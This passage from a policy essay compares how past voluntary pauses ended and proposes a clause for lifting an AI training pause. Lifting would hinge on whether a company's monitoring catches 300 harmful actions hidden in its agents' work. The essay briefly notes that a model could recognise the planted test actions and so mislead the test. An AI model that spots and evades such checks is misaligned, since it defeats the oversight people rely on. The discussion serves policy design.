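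The researchers ended the pause themselves on 23 January 2013, in a letter with 40 signatories. They wrote that the pause had met its aims in some countries and nearly met them in others, because governments had reviewed their policies and the World Health Organization had issued safety guidance. They also thought that delaying the research was risky, since the virus might adapt to people in nature. Work could restart only where national authorities had settled the conditions, so laboratories in the United States, and those with American funding, had to wait for new federal rules, which the government published the next month.

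The pause held, though it lasted six times as long as announced. Lifting it country by country was sensible because laboratories that already had clear rules did not have to wait for the others. But the people who decided when to lift it were the ones who wanted to resume, much as at Asilomar, and their decision did not settle the matter for everyone else. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for a wider range of experiments on flu and two other viruses, and kept that pause until December 2017.

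### Why agreements ended, and whether looser terms helped

| Cause | Clearest case | Could looser terms have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Political attack | American banks leaving the alliance | Hardly, since the critics objected to membership itself |
| Legal risk and cost | The soy traders | Only by dropping the rule that went beyond Brazilian law, which was the point of the agreement |
| A large member's exit | Barclays, after most global banks had gone | Perhaps, if the change had come before the exits |
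| Loss of belief in the purpose | Anthropic's pledge to pause alone | They kept the policy alive without its main promise |

The banking alliance loosened its terms after its largest American members had left, but this did not save it. The looser terms did not address the political objection, and they drove out a member that wanted stricter ones. Anthropic's policy still exists and has become more detailed in some respects, but it no longer includes the unconditional pledge to pause.

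The soy moratorium is the closest to an exception. Brazil's 2012 forest law gave amnesty for much of the illegal clearing before July 2008, and the traders later moved their own cut-off date from July 2006 to July 2008. This allowed them to buy soy from land cleared in those two years but kept the main rule, and the agreement lasted about another decade. It might have survived without the change, but the concession addressed a specific complaint from farmers while buyers still supported the agreement.

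A pause among developers is probably most likely to end because a large member leaves or because people stop believing in it. A company that leaves takes customers from those that stay, which did not happen when a bank gave up its climate targets. People may stop believing in the pause if months go by and nobody can point to better safeguards.

### A model clause for lifting a pause

A clause for lifting a pause on training could read:

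1. **Trigger:** A signatory may resume training when its monitoring has caught all of 300 harmful actions that outside examiners hid in its AI agents' ordinary work, and when it has shared its monitoring method with the other signatories.
2. **Judge:** A panel of five experts, none with a financial interest in a signatory, decides by majority whether the signatory has met this condition, and publishes its reasons.
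3. **Deadline:** Each signatory takes the test by day 150. The panel rules within 14 days of each test.
4. **Default:** A signatory stays paused if it fails or if the panel does not rule. It may take the test up to three times. On day 300 the pause ends for everyone, unless four-fifths of the signatories vote to renew it for a fixed term.

The trigger is narrow enough for a panel to check. Monitoring that misses one harmful action in 100 has a 5 per cent chance of catching all 300 planted actions, while monitoring that misses one in 1,000 has a 74 per cent chance. Given three attempts, the weaker system would pass at least once 14 per cent of the time, so the number of attempts is limited. The test can still mislead if a model recognises the planted actions, or if the real danger is one the examiners have not thought of.

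Each company resumes when it passes, without waiting for the others, because otherwise a company that had fallen behind could fail on purpose to hold back the rest. The first to pass gets a head start, which rewards work on safety. Sharing its method limits that head start and makes everybody safer, but having to share could tempt a company to withhold its best method and submit one just good enough to pass.

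The panel keeps companies from judging themselves, which the flu researchers and Anthropic did. The signatories could appoint two members and a government two, and those four could choose the fifth. Naming substitutes and paying for the panel in advance would prevent it from lapsing as the ethics board did.

The deadline forces a decision because the pause continues by default only until day 300, then ends unless renewed. No company can end the pause early by obstructing the panel, and the pause cannot continue for years through inaction. The drawback is that it can end while a model is still unsafe. A legislature could reasonably choose the opposite default, because voters can replace it and it can change the law. But five companies would be much less likely to sign a pause that might never end, and competition authorities would be more suspicious of one. With a fixed date, legislators also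 know how long they have to act before the companies' promise expires.

Once the pause has begun, the signatories should be able to make the test stricter at any time, but they should have to wait until the next renewal to make it more lenient. Otherwise, companies that were tired of the pause could all fail the test and then vote for an easier one.
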